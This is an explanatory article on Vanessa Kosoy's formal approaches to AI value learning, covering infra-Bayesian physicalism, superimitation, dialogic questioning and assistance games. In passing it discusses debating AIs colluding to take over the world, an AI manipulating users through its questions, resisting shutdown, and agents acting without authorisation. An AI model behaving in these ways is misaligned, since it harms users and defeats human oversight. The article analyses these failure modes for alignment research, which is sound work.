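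The Choquet integral also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate the utility and the agent's beliefs from below, a program can approximate the integral from below too. The same isn't generally true of the standard value when missing probability means death and some rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism, and suggest that a principled way of scaling up the known probabilities might be better.

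### Is the worst case too cautious?

Regan and Boutilier call maximin conservative because it optimises against the worst possible reward function, even one under which every option is bad. Suppose the user also can't rule out that harvesting plants is a terrible wrong, which would make spraying worth −50, nets −40 and leaving the aphids alone −30. An agent using maximin would then leave the aphids alone, however large the harvest would have been. The most extreme function in the set determines the choice, even if the user takes it much less seriously than the others.

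An infra-Bayesian can reply that the AI should use probabilities wherever the user has them. If the user gives the view about plants a 1% chance but has no probabilities for the other two, nets are worth 0.99 × 4.5 − 0.01 × 40, or about 4.1. Spraying is worth about 0.5 and leaving the aphids alone −0.3, so the AI chooses nets again. This solves the problem if the three reward functions share a scale and the user can assign probabilities to the extreme ones.

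The examples of Omega and the trap are better arguments for caution, but both are about the environment. Omega picks the question that is worst for its opponent, and the trap's loss of 1,000 is much larger than anything the agent could win. No adversary chooses the user's values, and without a common scale, nobody can tell whether a mistake about insects would be worse than a mistake about tomatoes. The case for maximin is therefore much weaker for unsettled values than for environments the AI can't model.

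When the user's values are unsettled, it may be better for the AI to wait. Suppose leaving the aphids alone for a week would lose 1 under the crop reward and nothing under the insect reward, and the user will have made up their mind by then. Waiting and then following the user's decision is worth 9 under the crop reward and 6 under the insect reward. With the numbers in the original table, waiting is better than acting now by both maximin and minimax regret. But if the user still hasn't decided after a week, the AI will face the same choice with fewer tomatoes.

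## Values defined over computations instead of observations

A perceptible reward is a function of the AI's actions and observations, and an instrumental reward is a function of predictions about them. But Alice, who wants a stranger to survive malaria, has never seen the AI's camera feed, and her wish isn't about it.

Kosoy later moved to a model in which values are about computations. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), the value function takes as input which programs the universe runs and what they output. "Physicalism" here means that the AI describes the universe without giving itself a special place in it.

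The original aim was better prediction. An AI that describes the world in camera pixels may take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black, because that condition is short to state in pixels. An AI that starts from physics gives the idea almost no weight, because "someone threw a towel over this camera" is a very complicated condition to state in terms of particles.

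### Three programs and a mosquito net

Suppose the AI has to decide whether to send the stranger a mosquito net. WELL is a program that computes what the stranger's brain does on a healthy morning, and ILL computes what it does on a morning with malaria. Each outputs 1 if the stranger decides to go outdoors and 0 if not. The third program is the AI's own code, which outputs "send" or "keep".

The AI starts with a list of possible outputs. For WELL and ILL, in that order, they are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one is correct, since a program's output is a mathematical fact, but the AI may not know which.

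The AI also needs a hypothesis that connects these outputs to physics. In this example, the hypothesis is that if the net arrives, the stranger goes outdoors exactly when WELL outputs 1, and if it doesn't arrive, exactly when ILL outputs 1.

The **bridge transform** turns this hypothesis into beliefs about which programs are running. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy explains that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose the net arrives and the stranger goes outdoors. These facts fit items 10 and 11 but not 00 or 01. WELL outputs 1 in both, so WELL is running. ILL outputs 0 in 10 and 1 in 11, so nothing in the village depends on its output.

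The dependence can also be partial. Suppose the stranger goes outdoors on 80% of mornings if WELL outputs 1 and on 20% if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 40%, so the probability that WELL is running is at least 60%.

The value function has the form V(γ, α), where γ is the correct item on the list and α is the set of items that the physical facts leave open. Kosoy and Appel use losses, which are values with the sign reversed. Alice's V could be 1 if every item in α gives WELL the same output, and 0 otherwise. The AI chooses by supposing that its code outputs "send", then that it outputs "keep", and comparing the results. Sending the net makes the universe run WELL, so sending it is worth 1 even if nobody ever looks at the stranger.

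Alice and the AI can share this function exactly, even though they observe and act on the world in different ways. If rewards were defined on histories, a designer would first have to translate Alice's observations into the AI's. But if Alice has a selfish value, such as wanting to be happy, her V refers to her own program, and the AI has to keep that program in the formula instead of substituting its own.

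A new theory of physics doesn't change what WELL computes, so the AI avoids an ontological crisis. But somebody has to specify the programs. Kosoy and Appel did this for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. They suggest that an AI could similarly value diamonds if its goal were for the universe to run a simulation of some physics in which diamonds are defined. They don't yet know what to do if that physics involves chance. For human values, the simulation would need a "theory of people", which nobody can write down today.

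The underlying mathematics is better established. Kosoy and Appel prove the main properties of the bridge transform for finite sets. They also prove that their theory gives the same values as the ordinary one when there is a clean boundary between agent and environment, under some conditions on what the agent's computer can simulate. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024), which applies the theory to quantum physics, still calls the framework "somewhat tentative".

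### The monotonicity condition

In the 2021 theory, running more programs can never lower an agent's value. Kosoy and Appel call this the **monotonicity principle**, and it comes from how the bridge transform treats missing detail.

When the stranger is well and outdoors, the facts are consistent with both 10 and 11. But a closer look at the village might reveal something that also depends on ILL, since any description of the world could omit such details. For example, Kosoy suggests that quantum fields might be based on something smaller that encodes suffering humans. The bridge transform therefore also allows the sets {10} and {11}, in which ILL is running. As a result, the AI can never be sure that a program isn't running, though it can be sure that one is.

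The agent judges each action by its worst case over a credal set, so wanting a program not to run has no effect on what the agent does.

| What the user wants | Send the net | Keep the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WELL to run (worth 1 if it does) | 1 | 0 |
| ILL not to run (worth −1 if it does) | −1 | −1 |

The second user only wants the stranger not to suffer from malaria, which is an ordinary wish. But the AI has no reason to send the net, because ILL might be running somewhere whether or not the AI sends it.

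For a selfish agent, the condition makes death the worst possible outcome and extra copies of itself never harmful, which is a problem for an AI that people may want to switch off. The condition also prevents two AIs from having exactly opposite values, because V and −V can both satisfy it only if V is constant. Kosoy has pointed out that in a safety scheme where two AIs debate each other, they would therefore cooperate to take over the world and then run each debater with the input "I won the debate".

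Of the responses Kosoy and Appel considered, they found it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the condition and that humans aren't perfect physicalists. They also argued that the harm to a user might be small. The AI would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but a lot must already have gone wrong before it faced that choice. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them bad, but it would usually have no incentive to.

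This seems too optimistic. An AI that tests drugs on detailed simulations of patients has an incentive to create simulations that contain suffering, and a monotone value function would not penalize this. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year later, Kosoy herself called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

### Removing the condition

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025) introduces a "conservative" bridge transform. It keeps only the largest sets that the original transform allows, those with the fewest programs running. In the village, it keeps {10, 11} and drops {10} and {11}, so the AI concludes that ILL isn't running. For the user who wants ILL not to run, sending the net is now worth 0 and keeping the money is worth −1, so the AI sends the net.

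The article proves that the new transform always gives consistent beliefs about which programs are running, and that it can produce any consistent beliefs of this kind. Consistency includes a rule that an AI can't be certain of a program's output unless the universe runs the program. For example, an AI can't be certain that 7 × 9 = 63 if nothing in the universe depends on the answer.

Under the original transform, learning more could only narrow down what the AI considered possible. The revised transform lacks this property, called refinement. The article's counterexample amounts to one program with two possible outputs and a universe with a single physical state. An AI that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program isn't running. If it then learns the output, it concludes that the program is running, which it had previously ruled out.

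Kosoy and Appel mentioned almost the same fix in 2021 but set it aside because they expected the loss of refinement to damage the agent's ability to learn. No one yet knows whether it does. Neither version of the theory has regret bounds, and the 2025 article calls the missing link to learning theory the biggest remaining gap. The problem may also lie in infra-Bayesianism itself, since one critic argued in 2023 that it implies the monotonicity condition even without physicalism, given some reasonable extra assumptions.

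Without the condition, an AI can at least have a reason not to hurt the patients it simulates. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a patient in pain is the same computation as a patient in pain, so the AI would prefer rougher methods that narrow down the answer without computing all of it. Too strong an aversion to detailed simulations could stop the AI from learning, and the article suggests that the AI might have to ignore simulations on one trusted computer.

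### Physicalist Superimitation

A shared type of value function doesn't tell the AI which function the user has. Kosoy's proposal for finding it is **Physicalist Superimitation**, which she first called PreDCA and has since renamed Computational Superimitation. The AI would work out what the user is trying to achieve and then pursue it better than the user can. It would take four steps:

1. Use the bridge transform to find out which programs the universe runs.
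2. Pick out the programs that are agents, using Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence, which is high when a simple goal needs a complex program.
3. Identify the user among the agents by cause and effect. If the AI first wakes up in a room with the user, its text on a screen affects what the user sees, and the user's reactions affect what the AI's camera sees. No other agent is in such a short loop with the AI so early on.
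4. Infer a utility function from the user's program and act on it.

The program determines what the user would do in every situation, including those that never arise, so it contains far more information than a record of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains, since many utility functions fit even a complete policy. Kosoy addresses this with the measure in step 2, which gives a low score to a reward for doing exactly what the user does.

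This rules out the silliest explanation, but more than one may remain. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two computable utility functions, then around any future the two differ only by a scale factor and a constant. A commenter objected that in Go, valuing some weird position at −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't change the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture is false as stated, because one can change the utility of whatever follows an action that the policy never takes. A revised version might still be true. The gap is serious because an AI more capable than the user will reach situations that the user's own choices never lead to, where the candidate functions can differ.

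The inference also gets worse as the user gets less rational. Kosoy expects it to be exact only for a perfect optimiser, whom the AI couldn't improve on. For anybody else, errors in the inferred function might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more competently. She hopes better computing hardware will give the AI enough of an advantage, but has no proof that it will. The measure may also miss some strong agents, since "try every plan and pick the best" is a very short program. Kosoy accepts this and expects a realistic measure to account for computing time.

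To remove any incentive to manipulate the user, the AI would use the user's program only as it was before the AI began to influence them. This resembles the frozen rewards Armstrong criticised, and it is just as arbitrary in favouring the values the user has when the AI is switched on. If a person's values differ from moment to moment, Kosoy thinks the scheme may need to be extended, or the different selves may turn out to cooperate like a single agent.

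Kosoy called the proposal the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment. In 2023 she still described it as informal, and steps 2 to 4 depend on mathematics that doesn't exist yet.

### Whether people value computations

In this model, a thing and an exact simulation of it have equal value. Kosoy told Filan that one can find this objectionable or liberating. Filan asked about a quantum universe that contains a simulation of a classical one, and a classical universe that contains a simulation of a quantum one. No value function in the theory can assign a higher value to either.

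Many people would accept defining values over computations when the values concern minds, and would agree that a simulated stranger with malaria deserves a bed net. The definition is much less convincing for a user who wants a rainforest to survive. An AI could cut down the forest and run a perfect simulation of it without losing anything the user values under this definition. Some people want the physical trees to exist even if nobody ever visits them, so a defender could not explain their values as a desire for the experience of visiting, which the simulation could also provide.

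The number of copies of a program doesn't affect the value either. Kosoy argues that this number has no clear meaning, since nobody can say whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors is running one copy or two. On this view, eighty identical happy lives are worth no more than one, a conclusion some people will reject.

It is also unclear whether "running" is objective. The definition is so broad that even 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid count as running 7 × 9. Whether a program counts as running also depends on what the AI doesn't know. Kosoy has said that with ordinary probabilities in place of credal sets, more or less every program would count as running. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge the related problem that a program automatically counts as running under any hypothesis that fixes its output. Whether somebody is suffering shouldn't depend on what an AI believes. They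 reply that an AI that has learnt a fact is itself part of the universe, so the universe then contains a record of that fact. But they have not proved that two rational agents would agree about which programs are running. If Alice and the AI disagree about this, they can want different things even if they have the same value function.

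## Learning any of these models by questioning the user

Whichever model the designers choose, the AI still has to learn its user's reward function. In Kosoy's theorems on imperceptible rewards, the designers supply the function along with an experiment that measures it. In Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, the 2019 proposal for which she listed the five models, the AI asks the user instead.

The proposal is only a sketch. Kosoy presented it as her "draft proposal" in a talk at the *AI Safety Discussion Days* in August 2020, according to the event's programme. Nobody appears to have built it since then or proved that the whole scheme works. By 2023, the protocol in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* was Physicalist Superimitation, and Kosoy's more recent publications are about other parts of her theory.

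### One exchange

The AI has a mathematical model of the world that includes its actions and observations, the user's values, the ways something could manipulate the user or corrupt their answers, and the conversation itself. The AI writes its questions in a formal language that can refer to anything in the model. A question can ask for the probability of a statement or the expected value of a quantity.

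Suppose the AI in the greenhouse is considering whether to dig up a plant to check its roots. The exchange could go like this:

1. The AI forms the question "What is the expected reward, given that I dig up plant 7 and its roots are healthy?" in its formal language.
2. Real questions of this kind would be too complex for most users to read, so the AI attaches a plain-language explanation: "How good would it be, from 0 to 1, to learn that the roots are healthy?"
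3. The AI also attaches the best objection it can find to its own explanation, which is that digging up plant 7 will kill it. The user agrees with the objection and rejects the explanation.
4. The AI tries again: "How good would it be to learn that the roots are healthy, if plant 7 dies?" The user accepts this explanation and answers 0.6.

Once the user has accepted an explanation of "healthy roots", the AI can use that term to explain more complicated ones, and the two gradually build a shared language.

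The AI could also manipulate the user through its questions. Kosoy's defence is **quantilization**, choosing at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the best one. She assumes that useful questions are much easier to find than malicious ones. Suppose one random question in a million is malicious. If the AI picks from the best 1%, the chance of a malicious question is at most one in 10,000, even if every malicious question is among that 1%. Over 1,000 questions, the chance of asking at least one malicious question could still reach almost 10%, so the AI also has to learn which questions are dangerous as it goes.

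Kosoy has posed a simplified version of this problem. In each round, the AI either asks a question or acts, which earns a reward and ends the game. A "good" question gets the user's true estimate, a "bad" one gets no answer, and an "ugly" one ends the game with a reward of zero. If the AI expects a reward of 0.5 from acting now and 0.8 from acting after an answer, a question that is never bad is worth asking only if its chance of being ugly is below 37.5%. The research problem is to find conditions under which the AI needs few questions to do almost as well as if it knew the user's beliefs.

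### Measuring the AI against what the user knows

Kosoy aims to bound the AI's **subjective regret**, which compares the AI with a reference agent that knows what the user knows but not the true environment. This lets the AI learn a reward that no experiment reveals, as long as the user has beliefs about it.

In her example with T₊ and T₋, the AI cannot learn from its observations which action leads to the valuable state. Suppose the user thinks T₊ is 80% likely. An agent that knew this would always choose a₊, for an expected reward of 0.8 per step under the user's beliefs. An AI that tosses a coin has an expected reward of 0.5, so its subjective regret is 0.3 per step. It can reduce this regret to zero by asking the user one question.

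But if T₋ is true, the AI will choose a₊ forever and earn nothing after the first step. Its subjective regret is still zero, because the user would have made the same choice.

This target seems to prevent the AI from knowing better than the user. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they wrongly think smoking is almost harmless. Subjective regret gives a partial answer, because the user's beliefs include what they would conclude from new evidence. Suppose the user thinks there is a 5% chance that smoking is seriously harmful, but would accept that a study's results are 100 times more likely if smoking is seriously harmful than if it isn't. An AI that has read the study should put the probability of serious harm at 84%. But if the user thinks such studies are worthless, the AI has no reason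 to stop buying cigarettes for them.

The user can also have beliefs about computations they can't carry out. For example, they may trust a weather simulation that would take them centuries to work through by hand. The AI can run the simulation and act on the result.

Asking questions doesn't alone solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because answers are also behaviour. The scheme therefore needs the normative assumption that users mostly mean what they say unless something has manipulated them. This is more plausible than assuming that people always act in their own interest, though people also answer out of politeness or embarrassment. Kosoy thought it plausible that only agents who use language have values defined well enough to apply to unfamiliar situations.

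### A question for each model

The formal language can refer only to what is in the AI's model of the world. If the model contains a perceptible reward, the AI can't form a question about roots nobody sees. Kosoy doesn't write out questions for the five models, but for the earlier examples they could look like this.

| Model | What the AI needs to know | Question to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
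| Perceptible | R(*h*) for a history *h* | "How good is a day when the camera shows green leaves?" |
| Instrumental | R(μ) for a state μ | "How good is it for the roots to be healthy if nobody ever digs them up to look?" |
| Semi-instrumental | R(*h*, μ) for two histories and the same μ | "Ann has the tomatoes. How good is that if you promised them to her? What if you promised them to Ben?" |
| Dynamically inconsistent | The rewards of Monday's self and Tuesday's self | "Would you rather pick the tomatoes on Tuesday or on Wednesday? Which do you think you'll prefer when Tuesday comes?" |
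| Knightian | Every reward function the user would accept | "If saving the crop is worth 10, what are the lowest and highest values you could accept for spraying the aphids?" |

The AI can't ask the semi-instrumental question about every possible past, so it has to ask about a general rule, for example "Does anything matter apart from whom you promised the tomatoes to?" This is one reason the formal language must be able to express more than single outcomes.

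If the user's rewards are dynamically inconsistent, then on Monday they can report what they want now, but can only predict what they will want on Tuesday. A naive user will predict wrongly, so the AI should ask again on Tuesday.

To learn a Knightian reward, an AI should ask how much better one option is than another, as well as the range of values for each. In the aphid example, the fresh spray was worth 10 or 1 and the stale spray 9 or 0.5, depending on whether only the crop counts. The stale spray is worse under both reward functions, but the ranges overlap, so an AI that had only the ranges couldn't rule it out. If the AI also asked how much better the fresh spray is, the answer would be between 0.5 and 1. That difference is always positive, so the AI could rule out the stale spray.

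### Missing, changing and contradictory answers

Kosoy wants the scheme to work for users who can't answer every question, change their minds and contradict themselves.

If the user can't answer some questions, designers can assume that the other answers are enough, or they can weaken the target by comparing the AI with an agent that knows only the answers the user can give. The AI can also predict some answers from earlier ones, which saves the user time.

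If the user changes their mind, the AI uses the later answer. If two answers contradict each other, it explains the contradiction and asks the user to resolve it. Suppose the user values a working smoke alarm at 1, a silent one and one that always rings at ½ each, and a reversed one at 0.3. No instrumental reward based on a single test fits these answers, because the first three values imply that the reversed alarm is worth 0. The user might correct a number, or say that they would test the alarm twice, in which case the AI would use a longer instrumental state.

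*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a prototype with a similar step. An AI asks the user what they believe about a moral question, why, and how strongly. It then writes a summary for the user to confirm or correct. Everything is in ordinary language, so the user can check the summary but not how the AI represents it internally. Kosoy's annotations are supposed to let the user check that too.

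Recent tests with language models suggest that choosing the right questions is hard. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 43 planning tasks in which only an operator knew some of the facts. In one task, the AI plans rides for two vehicles. It doesn't know that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan, or that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which doesn't. The models found out 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar facts that didn't. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start.

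Tang and colleagues measure the value of a question by minimax regret, the same measure Regan and Boutilier used. The regret from not knowing when vehicle 1 must return is 0.353 for an AI that knows only the written records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. After every answer, an AI should therefore reconsider which question to ask next.

The study also included 19 human operators. After the AI proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated operator. A questioning scheme tested only on simulated users could therefore look much better than it is. Only 9% of the hidden facts changed the objective, so the study mostly tested questions about circumstances. Asking about values is probably harder, because users don't have their values written down in front of them, as these operators had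 the facts.

### Asking before an irreversible act

If the AI always goes by the latest answer, it has to decide when an answer is final. Under Kosoy's rule, the AI asks the user for a committed answer when it has to commit to something irreversible, and not much earlier.

Suppose a pear tree shades the greenhouse, and a tree surgeon is coming on Friday. On Monday the user wants to fell the tree, and on Wednesday they want to keep it. The AI should ask for a commitment on Friday, just before the work starts. It should also describe the Pareto frontier, which is the set of options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Felling the tree would add 30 baskets of tomatoes a year, pruning it would add 10, and leaving it alone would add none but keep the tree as it is. The AI can leave out a botched pruning that adds 5 baskets and kills the tree, because felling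 also kills the tree but adds more baskets.

The user can still change their mind on Saturday. The AI can't put the tree back, so Kosoy asks only that it make the best of the situation from then on. Her later version for users with inconsistent beliefs needs no separate commitment rule, because the AI waits whenever the present user expects their judgement to improve enough to justify the delay.

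*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, supports asking this late. Participants generally rated the agent's work as successful, but some regretted that it had acted without their authorisation. One had told the agent to send an email as soon as it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the email. Users may therefore not see an instruction given at the start of a task as a commitment. Several participants were also surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them, which a rule about irreversible acts wouldn't cover.

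### Doing no worse than a baseline

Kosoy adds a limit on **dangerousness** for cases where the AI can't model the user's beliefs accurately. The limit compares the AI with a baseline policy that is already fairly safe, such as doing nothing or imitating a person.

Let S be an event the AI can observe, such as the arrival of a better AI. Until S, one policy follows the baseline and another follows the AI's learning algorithm. After S, both switch to the policy that is best according to the user's beliefs. The dangerousness of the algorithm is the expected utility of the first policy minus that of the second. If it is zero or negative, running the AI until S is no worse in expectation than not running it.

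Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 a day in the greenhouse. The AI earns 0.6, but it exhausts the soil, so even the best policy can earn only 0.7 afterwards instead of 1. The better AI arrives after 100 days.

| | First 100 days | Next 900 days | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline until S | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| AI until S | 60 | 630 | 690 |

The dangerousness is 260. Without the switch at S, the AI would have looked better than the baseline over the 1,000 days, with 600 against 500. Kosoy wants the limit to hold for every S, so that the AI doesn't destroy opportunities that somebody could use later.

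The requirement would also discourage an AI from resisting shutdown, if the user's stated beliefs favour shutting it down. Harming the user to prevent shutdown would cause a permanent loss, and a long delay would lose reward for as long as it lasted. At most, the AI could delay shutdown briefly without doing damage.

Kosoy argues that an AI could meet this requirement by testing its predictions of the user's answers. If it draws questions at random from a fixed distribution and predicts 300 answers in a row correctly, it can be about 95% confident that it would get fewer than 1% of such questions wrong. This requires no prior assumptions about the user's beliefs. The AI would take only actions that the tested predictions show to be safe, and would otherwise follow the baseline.

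She doubts this is possible if the scheme needs debate, as in the exchange about plant 7, where an objection changed the user's judgement. The AI can test its predictions of how the user answers a question, but however many it gets right, someone might still think of a new objection that changes the answer. The dangerousness limit may therefore be incompatible with the scheme's main protection against misleading explanations.

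Kosoy later proposed a similar "Hippocratic principle", that an AI shouldn't leave things worse, by the user's beliefs, than the user would have alone. In her example protocol, the user keeps reporting their chances of success, and the AI repeatedly makes short plans that the user might have made and that improve those reports. A commenter objected that people misjudge many of the best moves in chess. Kosoy replied that such an AI would play much better than the user but perhaps not as well as an unconstrained AI, and that this might be good enough.

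### Assistance games

The best-known alternative treats value learning as a game between the user and the AI. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over θ and learns more from what the human does. Researchers now call this kind of game an **assistance game**.

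In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that the human strongly prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total reward of 46.92. If the human makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that they value both about equally, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The human loses 0.02 on their own items, but the robot's items are worth 4.1 more.

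In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the AI assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, so it would miss this message. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP whose hidden state includes θ. That pair is the best the two players can do if they can agree on their policies beforehand, which real users and robots usually can't.

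Assistance games have working algorithms, unlike Dialogic Reinforcement Learning. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve these games and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the approach to an environment similar to the video game *Minecraft*, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters.

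But the standard game assumes that θ never changes and that the human knows its value, so it can't represent a user whose preferences change from day to day, or one who hasn't decided whether aphids matter. In the 2016 version, both players also see the full state of the world, so the reward can't depend on hidden roots. A designer could add questions to the game as actions, but the answers would still be evidence about a single fixed reward function.

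Kosoy herself objects that an assistance game guarantees nothing if the AI's hypotheses don't include the truth about the user. She argues that there may be no general guarantee even if they do, because the user's behaviour may not contain enough information. An AI that can ask questions can get more information, but only if the user knows the answers.
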